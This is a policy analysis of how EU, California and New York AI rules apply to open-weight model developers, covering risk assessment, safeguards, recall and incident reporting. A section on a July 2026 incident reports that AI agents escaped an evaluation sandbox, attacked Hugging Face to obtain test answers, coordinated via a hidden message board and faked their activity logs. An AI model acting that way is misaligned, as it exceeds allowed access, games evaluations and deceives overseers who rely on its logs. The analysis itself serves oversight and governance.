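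The Omnibus did change who supervises products built on these models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility when the same company or group develops both the model and the product. If Moonshot offers a chatbot based on Kimi, the AI Office oversees both, but national authorities will generally supervise a chatbot that an unrelated company builds from the downloaded weights. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline had passed the previous August, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

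## The EU Code of Practice applied to a model anyone can download

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, provides that detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for the most capable models and divides most of them into numbered measures.

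The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of hosted models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The three models they gave as examples were all hosted: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, several measures mention downloadable weights, and many leave the choice of method to the provider.

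Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the Act's threshold. It signs the Code, plans to publish the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and has no hosted service of its own.

| Part of the chapter | Can the company comply? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release (Commitments 1 to 3) | Yes, as written |
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Yes, as written |
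| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | By another route: reports and public sources instead of logs |
| Decision whether to release (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) | Yes, as written |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall after release (Measure 4.2) | It can stop offering the model but cannot recall the copies |
| Robust safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Yes, if the model is acceptably safe without them; otherwise doubtful |
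| Protection of the weights (Commitment 6) | Yes, until publication ends the duty |
| Reports to the AI Office (Commitment 7) | Yes, but updates depend on what the company hears |

### Testing before release

The company must adopt a safety framework at least two weeks before release and complete a full risk assessment before publishing the weights. Every signatory has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Publishing weights is not in itself a loss of control in this sense, because whoever runs a copy can normally switch it off.

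The tests must draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant misusers could, and the chapter lists fine-tuning among the techniques for doing this. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, so the company has to test what its model can do after someone removes the refusals. The glossary supports this reading because its definition of "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards. The list of risk sources also includes "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

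Appendix 3.5 adds evaluation by qualified outsiders with no financial or managerial ties to the company. They need enough access to do the work, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods. These evaluations are part of the assessment that the company must finish before release, so it can't publish the model first and rely on volunteers to find the problems.

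A signatory may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint any. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

None of this depends on hosting, though it is expensive.

### Monitoring copies on other people's computers

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release, so that the provider learns whether the risks are still acceptable. The measure gives eleven methods as examples. Signatories must take them into account but don't have to use them all.

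Nine of the eleven methods work even if the company doesn't host the model. The company can collect feedback, open an anonymous reporting channel, provide incident forms, pay people who find flaws, set up public leaderboards, talk to affected groups and support outside research. It can also search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. It could collect reports of people breaking use restrictions too, but this would yield nothing here because the model's Apache 2.0 license doesn't restrict use.

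Another method is to log inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy, but the company never sees the inputs to a downloaded model. To identify some outputs, it might build a watermark into the model's writing and look for it in public text, but people who have the weights can try to train the watermark out.

The last method covers features that outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning. The wording limits that example to "models for which the parameters are not publicly available for download".

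The company can therefore comply with Measure 3.5 by using the methods open to it. Its information will be incomplete, because most of these methods detect only misuse that someone notices and reports. If a person plans a biological attack with a private copy, nobody reports it. Malware is easier to find because security companies collect samples, but a sample may not show which model generated it. Özcan and colleagues warn that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety".

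If the company also ran a chatbot on its model, it would have to monitor the model there. It would see a good deal of ordinary use, but someone planning an attack would have good reason to use a copy the company doesn't monitor.

The same measure requires signatories to give independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market. One accepted way is "making the model parameters publicly available for download", so the company meets most of this duty by releasing the model. Researchers also get better access than they would to a hosted model, because they can study the weights directly and the company can't cut them off.

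Signatories must also give selected researchers the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, such as a version trained to help with every request. The company would presumably not want to publish that version, but it can share it privately because the measure allows stricter selection and security for this kind of access.

The monitoring duty may also end too early for open weights. The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". People stop using a hosted model when its host retires it, but after a company takes down the download page for an open-weight model, other sites and hosting companies can continue to supply it. The definition doesn't make clear whether the model then counts as retired.

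### Deciding to release, and changing the decision

Under Measure 4.1, the company sets measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then explains which risks it considers acceptable and why. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people might circumvent or switch off.

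The safety margin should be larger for published weights. A host can block a new jailbreak once it finds one, and can withdraw the model if new tools make it more dangerous. A publisher's margin has to cover whatever people learn to do with the model for as long as copies circulate. The same test results could therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing it.

Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or can be foreseen to become so soon, the signatory must withhold the model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

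Before publication, the company can hold the model back as easily as a developer that hosts its own model can. After publication, its options are weaker. One option in the measure is to restrict a model "via adjusting licenses or usage restrictions", but an Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, and anyone with a copy may pass it on under the old terms. The company can also stop offering the download, but it can't withdraw copies that others already have.

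A partial recall might still be worth attempting. The publisher could ask the main hosting companies and download sites to remove the model. This might reach most ordinary users, but the Code doesn't oblige the hosts to agree, and a determined attacker would keep a copy. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applies to models, an honest but unsuccessful attempt might satisfy the wording, though it wouldn't make the risk acceptable again.

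### Safeguards that have to survive fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 is the hardest for an open-weight provider to meet. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the provider must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

The second phrase could be read leniently, so that a publisher can skip measures that need a server, such as filtering requests, and needs only the best safeguards that can go inside a model. It could also be read strictly, in which case a publisher would have to do more, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them.

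The earlier drafts offer some support for leniency. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said that measures might be "more or less specific and stringent" for some distribution strategies, such as open-sourcing, but not whether open-sourcing would call for more or less stringent ones. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was somewhat more favourable to publishers, saying that commitments might need adapting to "the different tools providers have available" where weights are freely released.

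The final chapter has no such sentence among its principles. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it directs readers to interpret every measure in light of that purpose. It also mentions fine-tuning attacks, which are easiest when a model's weights are published. The strict reading therefore fits the final text better, though neither the AI Office nor a court has to adopt that reading.

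The measure gives eight examples of safeguards. The company can filter its training data, train the model to refuse, and publish tools that help other businesses use the model safely. It could also release the model in stages, which in the chapter includes "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". It can't monitor or filter what happens on other people's machines.

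Refusals alone would be a poor basis for compliance, given how cheaply people remove them. Whether filtered training data or tamper-resistant training can do better is an empirical question. (A later section covers the experiments.)

Commitment 5 requires whatever safeguards are needed to make the risks acceptable, and Appendix 3.3 ties the depth of testing to how much the decision depends on particular safeguards. The company can therefore also comply by showing in its assessment that even the fully modified model is too weak to cause a systemic harm. In that case the model's refusals don't need to withstand modification, and the company can treat them as a convenience for ordinary users. A company that publishes the weights of a more dangerous model can't comply this way, nor can it argue, as a host can, that its filters, monitoring and account checks make the risks acceptable.

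### Security until publication

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect the weights from theft by insiders and outside attackers. The chapter describes the outside attackers as a team of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories must keep a register of every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and limit who can access them.

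For each model, these duties last "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The company can comply with them as written until release day, when they end. If it keeps the version with the fewest safeguards private, it may still have to protect that version, because the glossary treats different versions separately for some purposes under this commitment.

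The Code requires a host to guard its weights against a €1 million theft attempt, but lets a publisher give the same kind of weights to everyone if it has first decided under Measure 4.2 that the risks of publication are acceptable. If it made that decision honestly, theft after release adds no risk. Before release, a thief could get a model the company is still testing, or a version it would later have decided not to publish.

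A signatory is also exempt from Commitment 6 if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Every strong open-weight release therefore relaxes the security duties of companies with weaker models. The rule makes sense as a judgement about marginal risk, because an attacker would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Under this rule, the company in this example might not have to take any security measures if a better open-weight model were already available.

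### Reports that depend on other people's news

Before release, the company has to write a Model Report for the AI Office, and it can provide everything the report requires. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is and what would make the reasoning fail. It also includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out.

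The reporting deadline works less well for open-weight models. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, but it can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The signatory must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. After reading the full report, the office could still have the provider withdraw a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, the test results might arrive three weeks too late to stop the release.

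Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for release. Examples include a serious incident, better testing methods, and a change in the model's abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power. The wording does not limit these changes to ones the company makes, so a stranger who fine-tunes the model to be better at hacking could trigger an update.

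The company only has to act within a reasonable time of learning about the change, so it doesn't break the rule by missing a change it couldn't have discovered. If it does find out, it can rerun its tests and tell the AI Office that the model is now too dangerous, but it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

The company must also send an update every six months while the model is among its most capable. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed. The chapter counts access to tools among a model's opportunities, and other people will keep connecting the model to new tools, so its opportunities can change even though its weights are fixed.

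The Code's wording doesn't clearly cover a company that first hosts a model and later publishes the weights. Publication changes how people can use the model, so it should trigger a new assessment. But a provider must finish the update before release only if it makes "a deliberate change to a model", and publishing the weights doesn't change them. The safer interpretation is that the company must reassess the model before publishing, since Measure 4.2 applies to making a model available as well as to developing it.

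The remaining measures pose few problems for open-weight releases. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk within the company, keep documentation for at least ten years, and publish summaries of their framework and reports where this helps reduce risk. They must also describe how the model fits into other products, but only as far as they know. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, raises separate difficulties for open weights, which the next section covers.

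### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A provider can avoid some of this work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one, called a safe reference model. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk.

The reference model must have gone on the market before July 10, 2025, or have passed the full assessment, with its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model to judge it. The chapter assumes this if the provider built the model or has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

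The new model must then meet three tests:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, opportunities to act or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluators or the special researcher access under Measure 3.5. If it passes for every identified risk, its provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider still has to identify and assess the risks.

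An open release can use this route if the reference model is also open-weight. It would struggle to use a hosted model as the reference, even one with identical weights, because publication removes the host's filters and lets anyone fine-tune the model, which usually creates a different way to cause harm. The exception is a model that would be harmless even without its safeguards.

Under the date rule, older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, count as having met the first condition whether or not they were assessed to the Code's standard. But a frontier model at the end of 2026 would score far higher than Llama, so Llama would be no use as a reference for it.

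If the imaginary model were weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download, the company still couldn't use Kimi as its reference unless Moonshot had completed the assessment and sent the AI Office a report. Otherwise, the company would have to do its own assessment. It could cite Kimi there to argue that its model adds little risk, since Measure 3.1 includes the abilities of other models on the market among the evidence to gather.

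If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. An open-weight provider might discover only when it completes that work that it should never have released the weights.

### What open-source organisations asked for

The most successful request came from the Open Source Initiative, which objected to early drafts that required providers to adopt an acceptable use policy and prohibit certain uses. Its *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* argued that this would force developers to choose between the Code and open source, because an open-source licence can't discriminate between purposes. It added that the bans would be unenforceable, since users could remove or ignore them.

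The second draft didn't fix the problem, so the organisation and its allies wrote to the chairs. The third draft, released on March 11, 2025, made use policies optional and exempted developers of open-source models from having to prohibit certain uses. The drafters later reversed a small part of this. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that under the final copyright rules open-source developers must warn users in the documentation against infringing copyright, "without prejudice to the free and open-source nature of the license".

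Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, was less successful. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, it argued that the list of risks followed the priorities of a few large developers and neglected more likely harms, such as widespread failures caused by AI-written code. It wanted independent researchers to direct work on risk, with developers supplying information and expertise. Small developers could then share methods instead of each inventing their own.

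By the third draft, the list had narrowed to the four risks in the final text. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted that developers could measure the risk of cyberattacks, but called the other three "an impossible challenge" for open developers. It argued that a small team could never prove it had been careful enough, because there was no scientific consensus on how to test for these risks. It asked the drafters to at least move the three to a list of optional risks until the next review. The final chapter kept all four compulsory.

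The objection was stronger in March 2025 than it is now. Hugging Face relied partly on a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models of the time. Less than a year later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Poor tests are also a weak argument for publishing weights without testing, because a developer can't reverse publication. Hugging Face's point about cost remains fair. The final text lets smaller companies shorten their reports and seek help from the AI Office, but they must still assess the four risks.

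Hugging Face also doubted that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, because small teams were already building very capable models on top of open ones. The chairs later warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold and urged the Commission to update it.

In *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025), Mozilla said it had sought "proportionate treatment" for open-source developers, while supporting duties on large AI companies so that smaller ones wouldn't have to do all the checking. With Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, it published a guide to help open-source developers work out which rules apply to them.

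These organisations won changes to the rules on licences and paperwork, where a use ban would have conflicted directly with open source. Hugging Face did not object in either of its two posts to post-market monitoring or recall, the duties that most clearly assume the developer hosts the model.

### Meta's refusal and the publishers that signed

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He didn't mention open weights, although Meta was then the best-known American company publishing them.

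Kaplan's second complaint has some basis. For instance, Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to carry it out, whereas Appendix 3.5 of the Code normally does. But refusing to sign does not free Meta from the Act's requirements, which it must meet in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers, so the AI Office may well compare Meta's alternative with it.

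Other companies that publish weights did sign. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. xAI's choice of that chapter suggests that it is not plainly incompatible with publishing weights.

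But signing the chapter doesn't prove that a company can follow it for an open release. Most of these companies also host models, and the chapter fits hosted models better. Mistral signed all three chapters, but it classifies Mistral Large 3 as an ordinary general-purpose model. Under that classification, the safety chapter doesn't apply, and Mistral hasn't had to show that the model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning. Amazon's Ergo could be a better test if its training passed the threshold.

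The signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a good place to decide how robust a downloadable model's safeguards have to be. Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon can take part as signatories, but Meta can't because it didn't sign the Code.

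## Incident reporting by developers who cannot see how their models are used

A developer can only report an incident it knows about. A company that hosts its model may find incidents in its logs, but one that has published the weights usually has to hear about them from a victim, a journalist or another business. California, New York and the EU all have laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't apply to incidents it never hears about. Open-weight developers can therefore comply fairly easily, but they may not tell the authorities much.

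### Three reporting duties

SB 53, the narrower law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report can be very short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

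New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the final text from the New York State Senate replaces the first version entirely. The amended act is close to California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Incident reports in New York will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

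Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for signatories.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
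| What counts | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and some deception of the developer by its model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
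| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Normally 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Because the thresholds differ, some of the strongest open-weight models could fall under the EU duty but not the American ones. By the rough arithmetic in the section on the AI Act's exemption, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the EU's threshold after about nine trillion tokens of training and California's after about 90 trillion, six times what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count toward the threshold, so Kimi might still be covered in California. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold but doesn't require it.

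California's SB 53 also distinguishes "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Only they can be fined for failing to report incidents, up to $1 million per violation. A startup below that threshold that raised enough money to train a frontier model would still have to report incidents, but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 if it didn't. New York now uses a revenue test for large developers too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

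### What counts as an incident once the weights are public

The definition of an incident that California and New York share includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or theft, if someone dies or is injured as a result. This works for an open-weight developer until the weights are released. After that, anyone may download them, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people modify them however they like. Someone who removes the model's refusals has done nothing unauthorised, so this part of the definition wouldn't apply even if the modified model contributed to a death.

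The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the only kind of incident that could give the state an early warning, because no one has to be hurt. But a downloaded copy isn't under the developer's controls or monitoring, and if it deceives a hospital that runs it, it hasn't deceived "its frontier developer". An open-weight developer can therefore have an incident of this kind only in its own laboratory or on its own hosted service.

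Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. The law doesn't say who has to lose control of the model, but elsewhere it refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which suggests that a user's loss of control would count. If so, the reporting requirement covers downloaded copies, though the developer may never hear about the accident.

Finally, SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The requirement applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It plainly covers published weights, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification,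 copying", and a developer's deployment can count as contributing to the catastrophe.

SB 53's reporting threshold is high, though. In the SB 1047 example, a stranger used a modified model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The company that published the model wouldn't have to report this attack under SB 53, because the damage is less than $1 billion. It probably wouldn't have to report a much more destructive attack either if the stranger closely directed the model, since a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

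The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, including harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If a stranger used an open-weight model to do serious and irreversible damage to a European power grid, a developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have two days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Only the developer would have this duty, because the stranger wouldn't count as a provider. The AI Act doesn't specify whether an incident with a modified copy counts as an incident with the original model. If it doesn't count, a trivial change to the model would end the developer's duty to report.

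Governor Hochul's approval memo for New York's RAISE Act says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Berman and Oberfield, in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), read this as softening liability, since developers can explain which parts of an incident were outside their control. The memo isn't the statute, but it implies that a developer may have to report incidents involving a third party's modified version, even if the report has gaps.

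### Whether a developer has to look for incidents

California's reporting clause doesn't require developers to search for incidents. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but they choose the methods. A large open-weight developer could promise to read an inbox and check the news once a month, and the state could fine it only for failing to do so. It would need the inbox anyway, because every frontier developer must give the public a way to contact it when it releases a new model.

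New York's clause is somewhat stricter. Under the wording reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours can begin once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If a security company sends the developer convincing evidence, the developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But the 72 hours don't begin until the developer learns the facts, and the clause doesn't require it to look for them.

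The EU comes closest to requiring developers to search for incidents. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents. To do this, signatories to the Code must consider the post-market monitoring methods discussed in the previous section, review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and help users and modifiers report problems. An open-weight developer can do all of this, but it would find it harder to complete the incident report the Code requires, because the report covers the chain of events and the inputs that led to the harm. The Code lets signatories record what they don't yet know.

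A developer that knows less about how its model is used may therefore have to report less. Suppose two companies publish similar models, but only one pays analysts to study malware and follow criminal forums. If criminals use both models to cause reportable harm, that company is more likely to find out and have to report it. It will also have created records that a victim's lawyer could use to show what it knew. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments: if a company only has to report what its assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

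In California this incentive is probably modest. Reports are brief and exempt from public records requests, so filing one is a small burden, and it seems unlikely that a company would publish its weights just to avoid it. Ignorance also has limits as a strategy, because a disaster that kills more than 50 people would be in the news anyway, though the developer could still avoid learning whether its model had a part in it.

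The state would have trouble catching a developer that didn't look for incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, but an employee of an open-weight developer can't report an incident that the company never heard about.

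### What OpenAI's logs added in July 2026

The advantage developers have when they host their own models became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, which can use tools and take many steps without supervision, inside a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped through an unknown flaw in the sandbox's software package store. They then attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

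Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attackers had taken more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later.

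OpenAI's records then allowed a much fuller account. The company identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups found about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board set up by other agents, and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so even a host's records need checking.

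If a stranger had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face could have detected and stopped it in the same way. But the developer would have had no logs to match against the attack, and the victim might never have learned which model was used. Arnold and Llerena list questions officials would want answered after such an incident, including what prompts the models received, which safeguards were running and how long detection took. If the model was a private copy, the attacker might be the only person able to answer them.

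California's law did not result in an incident report, even though OpenAI had the logs. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold". No one had died or been injured, and the damage wasn't catastrophic, so only the provision on deceptive models could have required a report. That provision excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. On August 26, the investigators reported that logs had been faked, which strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that the harder question is whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

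The EU Code fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the harms it lists, so a breach that does limited damage may not qualify.

Hosted developers' voluntary disclosures are also incomplete. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Logs make it possible to reconstruct an incident, but someone still has to examine them and be willing to publish the result.

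After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Open-weight developers could meet this requirement as well as other developers, because they still control their models at that stage. It wouldn't help them detect misuse of downloaded copies.

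California may change its rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For open-weight models, a lower reporting threshold would help only if information about incidents reached the developer or if someone other than the developer had to report them.

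### Other ways to learn about misuse

An open-weight developer can still learn something about how people use its model. The most detailed discussion is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, wrote it with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They recommend several indirect sources of information.

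The cheapest way for a developer to learn of incidents is a reporting channel for users, researchers and victims. It works best for faults that ordinary users notice, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice. It works less well for attacks, because the victim has to know which model the attacker used. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own security staff, couldn't at first identify the model used to attack it.

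Developers can also watch for modified versions on public sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. They may find copies that someone has altered to stop refusing requests, and see how often people download them. Such a copy shows that a safeguard has failed, but not that anyone has caused harm with it. None of the three laws treats publishing one as an incident in itself. The search would also miss private copies. Finding a public copy can still be a useful warning, because these copies spread to people who couldn't have made them.

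If the developer also sells hosted access, it can study abuse there and assume that people with their own copies are trying similar things. Tse and colleagues also suggest learning from abuse of comparable proprietary models, which would require the companies hosting those models to share the abuse they see. Both methods are better for identifying common kinds of misuse than for finding particular incidents, especially those caused by careful attackers.

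Watermarks and methods for tracing a model's descendants could help investigators identify the model used in an attack. Output watermarks could help when investigators have text from the attack, but tracing a model by its weights generally requires access to the suspect copy, which an attacker is unlikely to provide. Even a method that people can defeat is worth having, because reporting deadlines often depend on linking a known harm to a particular model.

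There is little evidence of how much these methods detect. Tse and colleagues say that indirect monitoring can reveal some classes of misuse but does not "close the visibility gap", and they don't estimate the share it detects. They say methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, and note that developers themselves acknowledge this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure, so an open-weight developer can at least prepare to handle reports, but this doesn't show that it receives them. California must produce an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents annually from January 1, 2027. The first may give a better idea, although it won't count unreported incidents.

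The best remaining source of incident information is probably the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, since they can keep logs. Tse and colleagues want hosting companies and download sites to take over customer checks and usage monitoring from the developer. A developer could ask its main hosts to report serious misuse, perhaps without identifying the customers, but a host that downloads a model under a permissive licence does not have to agree.

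SB 53 doesn't require incident reports from a company that hosts a model but hasn't trained a frontier model of its own. The host can report through the channel for members of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review those reports, while it has to review the ones from frontier developers. For open-weight models, this gives priority to reports from the company that published the weights, even though the host may hold the logs.

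## California's AI Transparency Act: from revoking licences to giving notice

California's AI Transparency Act also depends on what a developer learns after release. It requires hidden labels that let software recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. The original 2024 act required developers to revoke the licence of anyone who modified a system so that it could no longer add the labels.

A licence is the copyright owner's permission to use and copy a work. Someone who loses that permission still has working files but can't lawfully go on using them. A developer could therefore meet the duty to revoke licences without being able to shut down the model, but it needed a revocable licence, and the usual open-source licences don't allow revocation. In September 2026 California changed the act so that a developer can send a notice instead.

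### How the clause changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It required a hidden label giving the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The act never required labels in text, so the output of a text-only model needs no label.

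Each violation cost a provider $5,000, and each day it continued counted as a new violation. If a licensee kept using the system after losing its licence, the state could ask a court to stop it.

A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start to August 2, 2026. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 to revise it. Successive versions of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), changed the licensing clause repeatedly.

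| Version | What the provider must tell or require of licensees | What it must do about a licensee that removes the labelling | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | A contract term that keeps the labelling working | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
| SB 1000, February 2026 | A contract term that keeps the labelling working | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 9 draft | Licence terms that require compliance and allow termination | Terminate the licensee's authorisation | 72 hours |
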